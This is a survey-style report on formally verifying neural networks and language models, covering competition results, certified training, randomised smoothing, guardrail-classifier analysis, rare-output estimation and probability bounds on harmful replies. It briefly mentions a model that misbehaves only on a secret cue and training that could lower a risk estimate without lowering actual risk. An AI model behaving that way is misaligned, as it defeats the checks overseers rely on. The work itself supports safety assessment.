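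The vision transformers are tiny versions of a common modern design that cuts a picture into patches and combines them using attention, the mechanism behind today's language models. They have two or three layers, and the benchmark's creators replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. Attention is still difficult to verify because it multiplies numbers that all depend on the input. A ReLU becomes exactly linear once the verifier fixes it as on or off, but splitting the range of a product only improves the approximation, without ever making it exact.

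The transformer questions are also harder than a random sample would be. The creators first removed every picture for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, then every picture that a simple CROWN-like method could verify. They kept 100 of the remaining pictures for each network. The result of 123 out of 200 is therefore a success rate on pictures that had resisted both attack and easy proof, and it says nothing direct about the share of all pictures on which these networks are robust. (Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the filtering left few known counterexamples that could expose a wrong proof.)

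The mismatch is even clearer in the other two rows. Five tools answered every question about the lattice networks, which have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Many of those parameters are zeros, added to fit the networks into a standard format. The stability network has 275 parameters, and the task is to check that a drone's controller returns the drone to a steady state from anywhere in a given region. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck proved 68 of these properties, and no other tool proved any.

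A high success rate can also reflect a specification that demands very little. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether indoor object classifiers give the same answer when the camera moves. Its networks have up to 7.4 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 questions. But the camera may move only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or rotate 0.00025 degrees, which is far less than a robot's camera would shake.

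### How much accuracy certification costs

The certified-training benchmark is more useful because its creator tried to verify all 10,000 test pictures for each of six networks. Three are the CIFAR-10 networks already discussed. The other three in the table are a wide version for changes of up to 8/255 and two networks for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Pictures and permitted change | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
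|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each picture and ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000. Those failures alone took nearly 35 days of computing.

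A faster verifier might considerably raise the wide network's certified accuracy at 2/255, because so many of its pictures remain undecided. At 8/255, even a perfect verifier could not raise the standard network's certified accuracy above 37%. That network labels about 20% of the test pictures correctly until they are altered by a permitted change that α,β-CROWN found, so only a better network could make those pictures certifiable.

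Ladner and colleagues used 60 of these questions in the competition, and α,β-CROWN settled 38. This rate is much lower than in the full experiment because they chose difficult cases. Of the 60 questions, 30% had timed out before, compared with 5% of the full set.

### Certifying a billion parameters

Much larger networks can be verified if they are designed to make a bound easy to calculate. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained image classifiers with one to two billion parameters and certified their robustness on ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs. They needed neither branch and bound nor a separate relaxation for every neuron.

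This method uses the Lipschitz constant, a number K such that moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than Kd. Suppose a network outputs a positive number for dogs and a negative one for cats. If its output for a photograph is f(x), no change to the photograph smaller than |f(x)|/K, the certified radius, can alter the label. With an output of 0.8 and K = 1, the radius is 0.8. With more than two classes, the method repeats the calculation for each competing class and takes the smallest radius. Once K is known, computing a certificate takes little more work than running the network once.

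A good value for K is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' constants always gives a valid one, but it can be far too large. For example, one layer might double its first input and halve its second, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together the layers return their inputs unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, multiplying the constants would give a certified radius about a million times too small.

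Hu and colleagues avoid this by building the network from operations that preserve or shrink distances. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, meaning they rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them. Ordinary training steps would destroy this property, so the researchers instead multiply each matrix by a small rotation. They approximate the rotation to save time, then correct the accumulated error once per pass through the training data.

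Hu and colleagues also had to replace convolution, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, which computes weighted sums over small patches of a picture. They proved that a convolution acting on a single channel, with the edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the picture and, if the weight is −1, reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts parts of its data in different directions and mixes them using its orthogonal matrices.

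Most earlier Lipschitz models had at most 32 million parameters, and their performance stopped improving as they grew. LipNeXt kept improving with size, and at a radius of 1 its certified accuracy on ImageNet was up to 8% higher than theirs. This is the strongest evidence that parameter count alone does not limit certification. But it doesn't help verify an existing network of the same size, which would not have LipNeXt's special layers. The approach also excludes standard attention, which has no simple Lipschitz bound.

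A radius of 1 is also smaller than it sounds. It measures Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change spread evenly over a picture with 150,528 values can move each value by only about 0.0026, or two-thirds of a step on the usual 256-step scale. The same radius would also allow a single value to change from 0 to 1. Certificates for Euclidean distance therefore cover a differently shaped set of changes from certificates that limit each pixel separately, and their radii are not directly comparable.

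### More memory and more GPUs

Developers train very large networks by spreading them over many GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried the same for verification, using two 48-gigabyte GPUs, and found that something other than the weights often fills the memory.

They first split both the weights and the verifier's intermediate calculations between the GPUs. For a network with a single, extremely wide hidden layer and about a billion weights, peak memory fell from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. For deeper networks, they had to use interval bounds in some places where CROWN would normally compute tighter ones. The bounds remained sound, but on a six-layer digit classifier they moved by up to 792, far too much for a useful proof.

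The second method stores half of each weight matrix on each GPU and assembles the full matrix only while computing its layer. The bounds are identical to those from a single GPU. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks, as long as CROWN was used alone.

With branch and bound, the saving disappeared because the verifier must store an adjustable slope for each unstable neuron, for every output it is bounding and for every branch in the current batch. For one digit classifier, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. The vision transformer with 75,000 parameters has only 0.3 megabytes of weights but needed about a gigabyte on each GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also proved a property of a large CIFAR-100 classifier this way, but the proof also ran on a single GPU, with slightly less memory. They suggest dividing the slopes between GPUs. Until someone does that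 and tests it on more than two GPUs, there is little reason to expect that a large cluster would allow proofs about much larger networks.

### Networks inside control loops

Proofs about a controller usually have to include the machine it controls. The network reads the machine's state and issues a command, the machine moves for a fraction of a second, and the network reads the new state. After each step, a verifier has to compute a set that contains every state the machine could reach. If that set also includes states the machine can't reach, they become part of the starting set for the next step, so small errors can grow quickly.

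*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 problems of this kind. None of the controllers has more than about 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. In one of the easier problems, the car ahead brakes suddenly and a cruise controller must keep a safe distance for five seconds. All four tools proved in less than four seconds that it does, although one assumed a controller that reacts continuously instead of every tenth of a second.

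A drone controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons was harder to verify. The drone has to settle at a given altitude within five seconds. The tool CORA proved this in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the range of each uncertain starting value by a factor of 100.

Two problems remained out of reach in their original form:

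- In CartPole, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart and issues a new command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the ten-second test. Only CORA obtained a proof, and only after reducing all four starting ranges to 40% of their width. The smaller set has less than 3% of the original volume.
- In spacecraft docking, the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other craft. Simulations suggest that the controller obeys this limit, but CORA's enclosures grew too large to prove it. JuliaReach found a proof when it halved the range of starting speeds.

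Training again made a large difference to verification time. In a navigation problem, two controllers with identical structures steer a robot around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of inputs.

These results can be compared fairly with those from 2025 because the problems and hardware were the same. Sasaki and colleagues report essentially no change in which problems the tools could solve. Some proofs became faster. For example, JuliaReach's time for a double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

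### Randomised smoothing

Developers can use larger ordinary networks if they accept a statistical guarantee. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed classifier, rather than to the network alone.

Suppose the noise added to each pixel value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Let p₁ be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's label cannot change within the Euclidean distance

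R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01:

1. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326.
2. The difference is 4.652.
3. Multiplying by σ/2 = 0.25 gives R ≈ 1.16.

The formula comes from a worst-case argument. Moving the original picture by a distance d moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The top label loses the most probability if the region where the network chooses it ends at a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. Then p₁ falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function, and p₂ can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + d/σ). The two become equal when d = R. These limits hold for a region of any shape, so given p₁ and p₂, they can be calculated without knowing the network's layers or weights.

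The probabilities have to be estimated by sampling, so Hu and colleagues call these guarantees probabilistic. If a developer picks a candidate label in advance and 1,000 out of 1,000 noisy copies receive it, then p₁ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. Since p₂ is at most 1 − p₁, this gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. A perfect result on 100,000 copies would increase the radius only to 1.91. More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities but makes the pictures harder to recognise. At σ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the noise is already half the full brightness range.

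Smoothing works for networks of any size, as long as they can be run enough times. The smoothed classifier needs many runs both for certification and for every answer it gives afterwards. If a developer certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the original network to save time, the guarantee doesn't cover the deployed network.

### Conformal methods

Conformal methods also treat the network as a black box, but they make a weaker claim. A simple version can test the requirement that an output y stays at or below 2.5:

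1. Draw 999 inputs at random from the permitted set and run the network on each.
2. Sort the 999 outputs and take the 990th smallest.
3. If it is at most 2.5, a new input drawn in the same way will meet the requirement with probability at least 99%.

This works because, ties aside, a new output is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It therefore has a probability of at least 990 in 1,000 of being no larger than the chosen value. This probability is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, including the first 999 draws, so an unlucky sample can give a misleadingly good result.

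A smoothing certificate covers every picture within its radius, including one chosen by an attacker, and the only uncertainty comes from estimating the probabilities. A conformal guarantee covers only inputs drawn at random in the same way as the sample. If thousands of pixels vary independently, random draws will almost never produce the coordinated pattern that an attack would find, so a network could pass a conformal test at 99.9% and still have a counterexample that an ordinary attack finds in seconds.

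Two competition tools, NNV and n2v, include conformal methods. Kaulen and colleagues quote the NNV team's explanation that the method handles large networks and inputs better but provides "only probabilistic guarantees". The competition has a single category for properties that hold, so the 1,028 properties that NNV reported as holding in 2026 may include some that rest on sampling rather than proof.

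## What can be proved about a large language model?

Nobody has proved that a large language model never helps with a forbidden task. Such a proof would need to define "help" and cover every prompt and every possible reply. Existing results cover much narrower cases, such as the last layer of a filter, the replies to one prompt, or a transformer with a few thousand weights.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It gives every token a probability of coming next, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The softmax formula that produces the probabilities never gives a token exactly zero, so every possible reply has some probability in the raw model, and it is strictly false that the model will never give a forbidden one. Researchers instead try to bound the probability of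 a bad reply, or study a model that always picks the most probable token.

### Neighbourhoods, definitions and loose bounds

Local robustness suits pictures because a slight change to every pixel leaves a picture looking the same. In text, the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on meaning. Adding "not" to "The patient is allergic to penicillin" reverses the meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. A model converts each token into a list of numbers (a vector), and a verifier could let those numbers vary slightly, but almost none of the nearby vectors belong to a real token. Synonyms offer a partial solution. If each of 20 words in a sentence has five acceptable substitutes, a specification can require the same answer for all 6²⁰ (about 4 × 10¹⁵) versions. But a proof would cover only those substitutions and not other ways of asking the same question. *Beyond Red-Teaming*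 (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) describes finding a usable neighbourhood for text as an open problem.

A harmful reply is also as hard to define as Bollig's dogs and cats. Researchers therefore use an *oracle*, a program that classifies a reply as acceptable or unacceptable. It might search for forbidden words or be another neural network trained to recognise toxic language. Every guarantee then applies to the oracle's classification. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that even whether a piece of code is secure is undecidable in general, so no oracle can classify all code correctly. An oracle that checks one reply at a time also cannot detect when a user splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions.

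The methods that work on small networks produce loose bounds on transformers. Attention, which already made small vision transformers hard to verify, computes a weighted average of vectors. Suppose two numbers each lie between 9 and 10, and each weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The average must lie between 9 and 10 because the weights add up to 1. Interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent and gives a range from 7.2 to 12. Better relaxations give tighter ranges, but the excess width still grows with depth. If it doubled at each of 32 layers, it would end up about four billion times as large.

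Designing the network to have a small Lipschitz constant, as LipNeXt does, could make a language model worse at many tasks. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that such a constraint forces attention to spread its weights more evenly, when many tasks need it to focus sharply on one token.

### Why querying the model is not enough

A verifier that ignores the weights and only sends prompts to the model avoids loose bounds, but it has to try every permitted prompt. Consider a model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt:

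1. Suppose a verifier reports "proved" after trying every permitted prompt except one.
2. Imagine a second model that gives identical replies to all those prompts but a forbidden reply to the remaining one.
3. The verifier would see exactly the same replies from the second model, so it would report "proved" again.
4. That report would be false, so the verifier is not sound.

Choosing prompts at random helps very little. If only one prompt is bad, a verifier that tries a random 1% of the prompts has a 99% chance of missing it.

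The number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰ prompts of exactly ten tokens, or about 10⁴⁷. Trying them all at a trillion queries per second would take about 3 × 10²⁷ years. Each additional token would multiply that time by 50,000, and real prompts often have thousands of tokens.

This lower bound applies only to verifiers that treat the model as a black box. The imaginary second model has different weights, so a verifier that reads the weights might rule it out. ReLU verifiers use the weights in this way when they prove a property for infinitely many inputs. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that verification is practical only for sets of inputs structured enough that a verifier can handle many of them together. The alternative is to accept a statistical guarantee.

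### The last layer of a guardrail classifier

Developers often place a *guardrail classifier* in front of a language model. This second model scores texts for harmfulness, so that the system can block texts that score above a threshold. In May 2026 Kezins and colleagues published a formal analysis of three such classifiers, which they had trained from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama classifier has eight billion parameters, but the proofs concern only its final layer.

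Each classifier turns a text into one long vector. The final layer multiplies the vector's entries by fixed weights, adds them up with a constant, and converts the sum z into a score between 0 and 1 using the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier, collected the vectors and drew a box around them, which they call the "region of harm". Interval arithmetic gives the exact lowest score in the box, because the calculation covers only a single layer. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

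A box drawn around toxic texts can also contain points that score below the threshold. Suppose the vectors had two entries, three toxic texts gave (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2), and the final layer subtracted the second entry from the first. The difference is 1 for all three, so each scores 0.73 and is flagged at a threshold of 0.5. But the smallest upright box around them also contains (1, 2), where the difference is −1 and the score is 0.27. Kezins and colleagues rotate their boxes to fit the data, which would remove this particular violation. In hundreds or thousands of dimensions, though, even a rotated box contains a lot of space with no data points in it.

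Every box tested contained a violation, for all three classifiers. Dividing the vectors into clusters and drawing a smaller box around each did not change the result. However, some of the 10,000 toxic texts had received scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below any threshold in the study. A single box around all the vectors was therefore certain to contain a violation, and running the classifier on those texts would have revealed the same failures.

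The verifier's counterexamples do not help anyone find more such texts. Each is a point in the space of vectors, and the vector compresses everything the classifier has read. Nobody has a way to turn an arbitrary point back into text, and most points probably do not correspond to any text. These counterexamples therefore lack the usual advantage of a counterexample, which is that an outsider can run it through the network and see the failure.

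Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with normal (bell-shaped) distributions fitted to the same vectors. The final layer's sum then follows a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions, so a formula gives the share that lies above the threshold.

| Classifier | Share above the balanced threshold | Share above the cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% |
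| BERT | 55% | 100% |

The balanced threshold gives the best trade-off between missed toxic texts and false alarms. The cautious threshold is low enough to catch all 100 toxic texts in a test set. For Llama the two thresholds are the same. For BERT, the cautious threshold raised many more false alarms, flagging 59 of 100 harmless texts compared with 6 at the balanced threshold.

The percentages describe the fitted distributions rather than actual texts. At the balanced threshold, BERT caught 86 of the 100 toxic test texts, far more than 55%, so a single Gaussian may be a poor description of its vectors. The guarantee also doesn't cover other types of harm, or toxic texts whose vectors fall outside the region. For Llama, the single box captured only 23% of toxic texts that had not been used to draw it. Even a perfect result would show only that the filter recognises certain vectors, not that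 the language model behind it refuses anything.

### Converting transformers to automata

Agarwal and colleagues (October 2026) try to replace the transformer with a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyse. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states and moves between them as it reads tokens. Each move has a weight. The automaton multiplies the weights along each possible path and adds up the products to get a number for the whole text. Computer scientists already have algorithms for comparing and simplifying weighted automata.

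The conversion begins by computing attention one token at a time. Suppose the first token has weight 1 and value 10, and the second has weight 3 and value 2. The weighted average is (10 + 6)/4 = 4. A recurrent network can get the same answer by storing only the running average and the total weight. It starts with 10 and 1, and after the second token it has ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 2 = 4 and a total of 4. (The published construction then divides by the total weight again, which is unnecessary because the average is already correct.)

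The next step is to build a table with a row for every beginning of a text and a column for every ending. Each cell holds the network's output for that beginning followed by that ending. If every row is a combination of a few patterns, the table has low rank, and an automaton with equally few states can reproduce it exactly. Otherwise the automaton is an approximation, and its error depends on how much of the table the patterns leave out.

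The table is far too large to fill in for a real vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, even beginnings and endings of up to two tokens require about 6 × 10¹⁸ cells, and each cell needs a run of the network. Agarwal and colleagues also describe a statistical test of whether a black-box model's outputs match a known automaton, but the number of samples it needs grows almost as fast as the number of possible texts.

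The theory covers only a single attention layer, while real models have many layers, and the researchers have not applied it to a real transformer. It guarantees that an automaton would approximate such a layer on short texts if someone had the resources to build it. Checking that the automaton never helps with a forbidden task would still require a definition of the task.

### Proofs from reverse engineering

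Understanding how a particular network works can make a proof about it much shorter. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithm a network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used it to prove how accurate 151 small transformers are. Each model has one attention layer and 8,320 weights, and has to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

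A computer can try all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, and doing so shows that the models are right 99.92% of the time on average. This brute-force proof takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and the aim was to prove a similar figure with far fewer.

The models use a simple algorithm. They attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copy whatever they attend to. If the largest number is 63 and the other three are all 62, the 63 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3) of the attention, or about 53%.

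Since attention computes an average, a proof does not need to check every combination of input numbers. For example, Gross and colleagues showed that the model must output 20 for the input 3, 7, 20, 9 if it outputs 20 for every input that ends in 9, contains 20 and uses at most one of 3 and 7. Checking only these simpler inputs takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

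Even shorter proofs gave weaker results. The best used about 2²¹ operations and proved only 70% accuracy, and some proved almost nothing. To save time, these proofs replace parts of the network with simpler approximations. Each approximation is accurate, but nobody understands any pattern in the small errors, so the proof has to allow for them all adding up in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues approximated three matrices separately, the worst-case error for their product was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. They expect the same problem in larger networks, where errors can accumulate over many layers.

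*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two follow-ups, by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. It presents the method mainly as a way to judge explanations, because an explanation that reflects real understanding of a network should lead to a short proof with a tight bound. That may be the method's best use for now. The guarantee is for average accuracy over equally likely inputs, and at 95.3% it still allows almost 800,000 wrong answers. A similar proof for a language model would need an explanation of billions of weights, and a bound on average behaviour would not rule out a rare forbidden reply.

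### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case assumptions about errors with assumptions about what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their study, is pursuing this idea for rare failures. If a model gives a catastrophic reply once in a hundred million prompts, a test with a million prompts will probably miss it, but each day a service that answers a billion prompts will produce about ten such replies.

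Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four methods for estimating the probability that a model chooses a particular rare token next. They used transformers with one, two and four layers. For each of eight types of random input, they ran the models on 4.3 billion samples to find the true probabilities, then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would probably miss the chosen token entirely.

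The most accurate methods used *importance sampling*, which generates inputs that are more likely to produce the token, then corrects for that bias. If the method makes an input 1,000 times as likely as normal, each success with that input counts as a thousandth of a success. This only works if the method can find some successes, so it has the same weakness as adversarial testing.

Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, can estimate the token's probability without finding an input that produces it. It records the network's final internal vectors for ordinary inputs and splits each into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 vectors into more than four billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token. Wu and Hilton found it less accurate than importance sampling but consider the approach promising. They give the example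 of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate at about 2⁻²⁵⁶. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains a secret cue would be a similar case, since testers would have little chance of finding the cue.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found problems with both approaches. Importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The splitting method tended to overestimate rare events because it treats the two parts of each vector as independent when they are only uncorrelated.

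Their own method estimates the probability of the rare event in stages. A probability of one in a million is the product of six probabilities of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate. The method moves a population of internal vectors through increasingly extreme levels until some would produce the token. It had less bias than the splitting method, and it was more accurate on the one- and four-layer models when over- and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, as they might in a safety audit, the older method could be the better choice because it tends to overestimate.

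All of these methods produce estimates without a guaranteed margin of error. Researchers could measure the error only because they calculated the true probabilities by brute force. The experiments also concern single tokens and artificial inputs made of random tokens. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that dangerous behaviour in real models would probably involve long replies or actions in the world.

More recent work by the Alignment Research Center tries, without running the network on any input, to do better than sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers. For example, if the sum entering a ReLU neuron is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The calculation resembles interval bound propagation but follows typical values instead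 of extreme ones, so small errors tend to cancel rather than add up.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that does this substantially more efficiently than sampling for wide, untrained feed-forward networks with random weights. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained two-layer networks. The organisation's working hypothesis, the *matching sampling principle*, is that for every architecture some such method does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks. Even if the hypothesis is true, an average over random networks is weak evidence about a particular trained one.

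The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the center's eventual goal of estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe and training the model until that estimate is acceptably small. The estimator would have to be very robust, because training could otherwise lower the estimate without lowering the actual risk.

### All the likely replies to one prompt

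Verifiers can already give sound bounds for large models if they consider one prompt and short replies. Wadhwa and colleagues built a tool called BEAVER that explores the possible replies as a tree, always extending the most probable unfinished one. Suppose it finds the following for some prompt:

1. The model gives a plain refusal with probability 0.85, and the oracle accepts it.
2. It begins with "Sure" with probability 0.10. All other beginnings add up to 0.05.
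3. Of the replies that begin with "Sure", some with a total probability of 0.06 violate the specification and others with a total of 0.03 are acceptable. The remaining 0.01 is unexplored.

The probability of an acceptable reply is then at least 0.85 + 0.03 = 0.88 and at most 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. These bounds need no confidence level, because the tool reads the exact probabilities from the model instead of sampling replies. Exploring more of the tree brings them closer together.

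Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used 300 prompts per task, most of them designed to provoke bad behaviour. They call a prompt *risky* if the probability of an acceptable reply is below 90%, *safe* if it is at least 90%, and *open* if the bounds do not show which. The table gives the results for writing insecure code and for producing toxic text.

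| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxic text: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

On toxic text, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a verifier that sampled replies with the same budget. Sampling wastes effort because it often repeats replies that the verifier has already counted.

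"Safe" is a weak label here because it allows the model to break the rule in up to one reply in ten. A much stricter limit could not be proved with this amount of computing. For Qwen3-4B, the most successful model on toxic text, the tool left an average of 22% of the probability unexplored. To prove that at most one reply in a million is toxic, the tool would have to reduce that share by a factor of more than 200,000 and find almost no violations.

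The replies in these tests had at most 32 tokens, and proofs about longer replies are much harder. If a model gives each token in a reply a probability of 0.8, a 32-token reply has a probability of about 0.0008, and a 500-token reply about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴⁹. At that probability, no list of 500-token replies short enough for a computer to check would cover a useful share of the total probability. Proving that a prompt is risky can be easier, because a reply with a violation near its start may count as a violation whatever follows.

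The guarantee also depends on access to the model's probabilities, so outsiders cannot use the tool on a closed model without the developer's help. It covers only random sampling from the raw model, and other ways of picking tokens would need a separate analysis. An assessor also cannot check a reasoning model's visible reasoning instead of its answers. In a small experiment with two reasoning models, Wadhwa and colleagues looked at cases where the code drafted in the model's reasoning passed the security check. BEAVER still certified the final answer as risky in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other.

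Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree for harmful replies. They compare the model's internal activations for harmful and harmless examples, then explore the branches that look most like the harmful ones. A poor comparison slows the search but cannot make the bound wrong, because the bound adds up only the probabilities of harmful replies that the search has found. On models from three billion parameters up to Microsoft's Phi-4, the search proved lower bounds on the probability of harm of between 10⁻³⁴ and 10⁻⁶ in most settings, where sampling found no harmful replies. A bound near 10⁻⁶ matters for a prompt that users send millions of times, but one near 10⁻³⁴ has no practical significance. Wadhwa and colleagues observe that this method can show that a model is unsafe but cannot show that it is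 safe.

### Certificates for many prompts

A *statistical certificate* extends such results from single prompts to a distribution of prompts. *Lumos* (2025) sets out the standard procedure. A tester defines a distribution of prompts, draws some independently, counts the acceptable replies and calculates a confidence interval. If 990 of 1,000 replies are acceptable, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate for that distribution is between 98.2% and 99.5%. The procedure works for models of any size because the tester only has to run the model.

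Wadhwa and colleagues combine this with their bounds for single prompts. They created a distribution by pairing ordinary requests with adversarial instructions, and drew 300 prompts from it for each task. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy distribution are risky for each of the five models, meaning the model reveals an email address from a leaked collection more than 10% of the time. For Llama-3.3-70B, at least 46% of the insecure-code prompts are risky. These results are strong evidence of danger, but a high rate of safe prompts would be less reassuring, because attackers do not pick prompts at random.

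Randomised smoothing can cover prompts that an attacker chooses, within a limited range of changes. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to certify that a detector still recognises a harmful prompt after someone replaces some tokens or adds text at the end. The experiments used a million random samples for each of 50 prompts and took about two weeks in total on eight powerful GPUs. Each certificate separately has 99% confidence, so if the sampling errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 is wrong could be as high as 39%. The certificates do not cover a harmful request worded in a completely different way.

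The closest result to a guarantee about all prompts applies to models with a narrow job, such as customer-support bots, and restricts what they may talk about. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) present VALID, a method that bounds the probability of an off-topic reply even when an attacker writes the prompt. Such bounds are possible because a check on the reply does not need to depend on the prompt. In the simplest case, a bot that can only send one of 200 approved replies will never send anything else, whatever a user types. But a general assistant has no narrow subject, so its developers would have to define the forbidden replies instead of the permitted ones.

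## When can a verified network still fail?

A verified network can fail because the verifier has a bug, because the computer that runs the network rounds numbers differently from the proof, or because the specification leaves out something important. It can also fail if, after the proof, somebody changes the network or a sensor breaks.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

In the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues penalised 1,135 answers from eight of the 13 tools.

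| Tool | Penalised answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on sentence classifiers, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
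| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These totals combine false proofs with reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample. Only a false proof would make a user trust an unsafe network. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out, so its total looks worse than it is. NeuralSAT would have finished third instead of fourth if it had answered "unknown" to the 94 questions counted against it.

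A low penalty total is weak evidence that a tool is sound, because the organisers can penalise a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if those outputs are acceptable. This does not prove the property, and the tool's developer describes its answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Even so, SobolBox received credit for 204 "proofs" and only two penalties.

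A verifier can also prove the wrong property if it misreads the specification. Until 2026 the competition's specification format had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different syntax. The new version of the format has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers for several programming languages.

### Questions with known answers

In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every question in the vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool could find a counterexample. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver, as Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *SoundnessBench*. ACT's perfect result on the same benchmark in 2026 therefore deserves some suspicion.

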